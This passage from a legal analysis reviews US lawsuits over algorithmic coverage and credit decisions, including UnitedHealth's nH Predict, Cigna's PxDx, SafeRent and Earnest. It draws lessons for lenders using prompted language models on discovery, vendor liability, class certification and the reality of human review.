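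Home insurers should take this ruling seriously when they write prompts for decisions about new customers. The surviving legal claim concerns the terms of insurance, and eligibility and price are terms at least as much as claims handling is. Someone refused insurance might also have a better argument that a home became unavailable, since mortgage lenders normally require cover. A challenge to prices is less certain to succeed, because an order to change a filed rate would intrude much further on state regulation than an order to change how an insurer checks for fraud. The ruling does not help applicants for car or life insurance, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover.

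### UnitedHealth, Cigna and the promise of a doctor's review

The health insurance suits rely more on an alleged broken promise than on discrimination. The plaintiffs say that their plans promised medical staff would make the decisions, and that software made them instead.

The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses for patients in skilled nursing facilities after a hospital stay. The patients had Medicare Advantage, private insurance that takes the place of the federal health program for older people. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth knew that the model had a 90% error rate and that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal, according to a summary by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory.

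If the error rate comes from successful appeals, then out of 100,000 refusals, 200 patients appealed and 180 won. We could infer little from that about the other 99,800 refusals, since people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegations, and Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes its Optum business as saying that the tool does not make coverage decisions.

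The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Its *Order* (2026) recounts that it let the contract claims continue, limited to what the plan documents promised. Those documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, though other changes at the company could have contributed.

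In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group later asked to add a defense based on the filed rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse to second-guess a rate that a regulator has on file. On September 1, a judge let it add the defense but did not rule on whether the defense applies. An insurer sued over a prompt that set premiums could try the same defense, but its position would be weak if the prompt had produced a price other than the one it filed.

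Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), is much closer to a rule engine. It checks whether Cigna's policy covers the procedure for the diagnosis on the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign off the refusal. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says that it designed the process to speed up approvals and that refusal letters give the specific reason and explain how to appeal.

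In March 2025, the court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. It let some of them proceed with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Courthouse News reported that the judge reasoned that letting software decide while a medical director "pushes the button" would conflict with the plan's plain language. He was assuming the plaintiffs' account to be true, as courts do at that stage.

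A loan applicant has no plan document to rely on, and US law does not generally require a person to decide on a loan. These cases are therefore relevant to lending mainly when a firm promises a human decision. If a lender's website says that an underwriter reviews every application, but a prompted model refuses half of them without human review, the lender has a similar problem.

### Whether buying the system was a defense

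None of these defendants has escaped liability by blaming a supplier, but none of the rulings directly addresses that defense. The cases against Earnest and Cigna concern their own systems, and UnitedHealth had acquired naviHealth.

The SafeRent case shows that a supplier can be sued directly. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Louis et al v. Saferent Solutions, LLC et al*, the 2023 ruling held that the Fair Housing Act applied to the tenant-screening company even though landlords, not SafeRent, rented out the homes. A company that sells a finished mortgage tool with its own prompt is in a similar position, especially if the tool returns "approve" or "refuse". A company that only rents out a general-purpose model is much less involved in the decision, because the lender writes the rule.

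For other loans, the supplier's legal position depends on ECOA, which applies to creditors. Under Regulation B, a firm is a creditor if it regularly takes part in credit decisions, so the seller of a finished tool might qualify. The lender remains responsible either way.

### Whether plaintiffs could see how the system worked

The Massachusetts attorney general's office investigated Earnest before any lawsuit and obtained its policies, model variables and internal chats, which is far more than most private plaintiffs see. Private plaintiffs must usually survive a motion to dismiss before they can get such records, and then argue over each category of document.

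Huskey shows how slow the exchange of evidence can be. In February 2024, the judge supervising it observed that the plaintiffs did not know whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He limited the first phase to software that separated suspicious or complex claims from simple ones, and told the parties to identify those tools before examining them in depth. The court also put on hold the plaintiffs' demands to seven outside companies, including Salesforce and Verisk. In January 2025, it granted State Farm a protective order and refused the plaintiffs' request to compel more evidence.

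The UnitedHealth plaintiffs did better. The court refused to split evidence-gathering into stages, then in March 2026 ordered the insurer to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why UnitedHealth wanted it and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covers the company's AI review board and projected savings on care after a hospital stay. But UnitedHealth may withhold the tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines.

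That exclusion would give a lender only a weak argument for withholding a prompt in a discrimination case, even though a prompt contains the rules. The Minnesota court excluded the rules because the contract claims depend on who made the decision, while a disparate impact claim depends on what the rules do. A prompt also shows how a system works and what its designers wanted, and the order requires disclosure of that kind of information.

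Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), but a large volume of documents doesn't guarantee understanding. For a prompted decision, the prompt, the applicant's file, the model version and a chance to run matched pairs through the system would be more useful than most of those pages. If the provider has retired the model, a court order to the lender cannot make those tests possible.

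Plaintiffs also need proof that the software handled their own case. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the court dismissed three people's claims because they had not shown that PxDx denied their treatment. The court ruled after Cigna submitted a medical director's statement. Another plaintiff says he learned of PxDx only from a news article. Similarly, a borrower refused by an ordinary letter would not know that a prompt was involved.

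Even if plaintiffs learn how the system works, they may be unable to sue as a group. UnitedHealth says in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that no class has been certified and that certifying one would be wrong. The parties in the Cigna case proposed that arguments over class certification run until March 2027. Cigna contends that each refusal depends on its own medical policy and facts.

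An April 2026 ruling helps insurers that make this argument. A federal appeals court voted 10 to 7 to decertify a class covering 90,000 written-off vehicles, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Wins Bid to Decertify Totaled Car Value Class Action* (2026). State Farm had used an outside company's reports that reduced the advertised prices of similar cars by a set percentage, on the theory that buyers negotiate. The court held that State Farm was entitled to show that it had paid each owner a fair value.

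Applicants whom a lender refused using the same prompt could challenge that prompt as a common rule. The lender could reply that the model assessed each file differently and that many of the applicants would have been refused anyway. Rerunning each file with only the disputed instruction changed could address much of that reply, if the model is still available.

### Whether the human review was real

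The plaintiffs in the Cigna case allege that its doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a denial.

Whether a quick human review is enough depends on what the reviewer has to check. If the only question is whether a code appears on a list, a doctor can add little by taking longer, and the dispute is over whether the plan promised more than that check. But an underwriter has to open the bank statement to see whether a language model counted a parent's gift as savings.

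The state objected to how Earnest's underwriters overrode the scores. They did so without consistent standards or records, which led to unequal treatment. The settlement lets Earnest keep human underwriting if it trains the staff, tests their decisions and controls their overrides.

In the UnitedHealth case, the court ordered the company to produce performance, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-hospital care. These records could show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool. A lender that claims its underwriters make the final decision should expect similar requests, covering how long they had each file open, how often they overruled the model, and what happened to those who overruled it more often than their colleagues.
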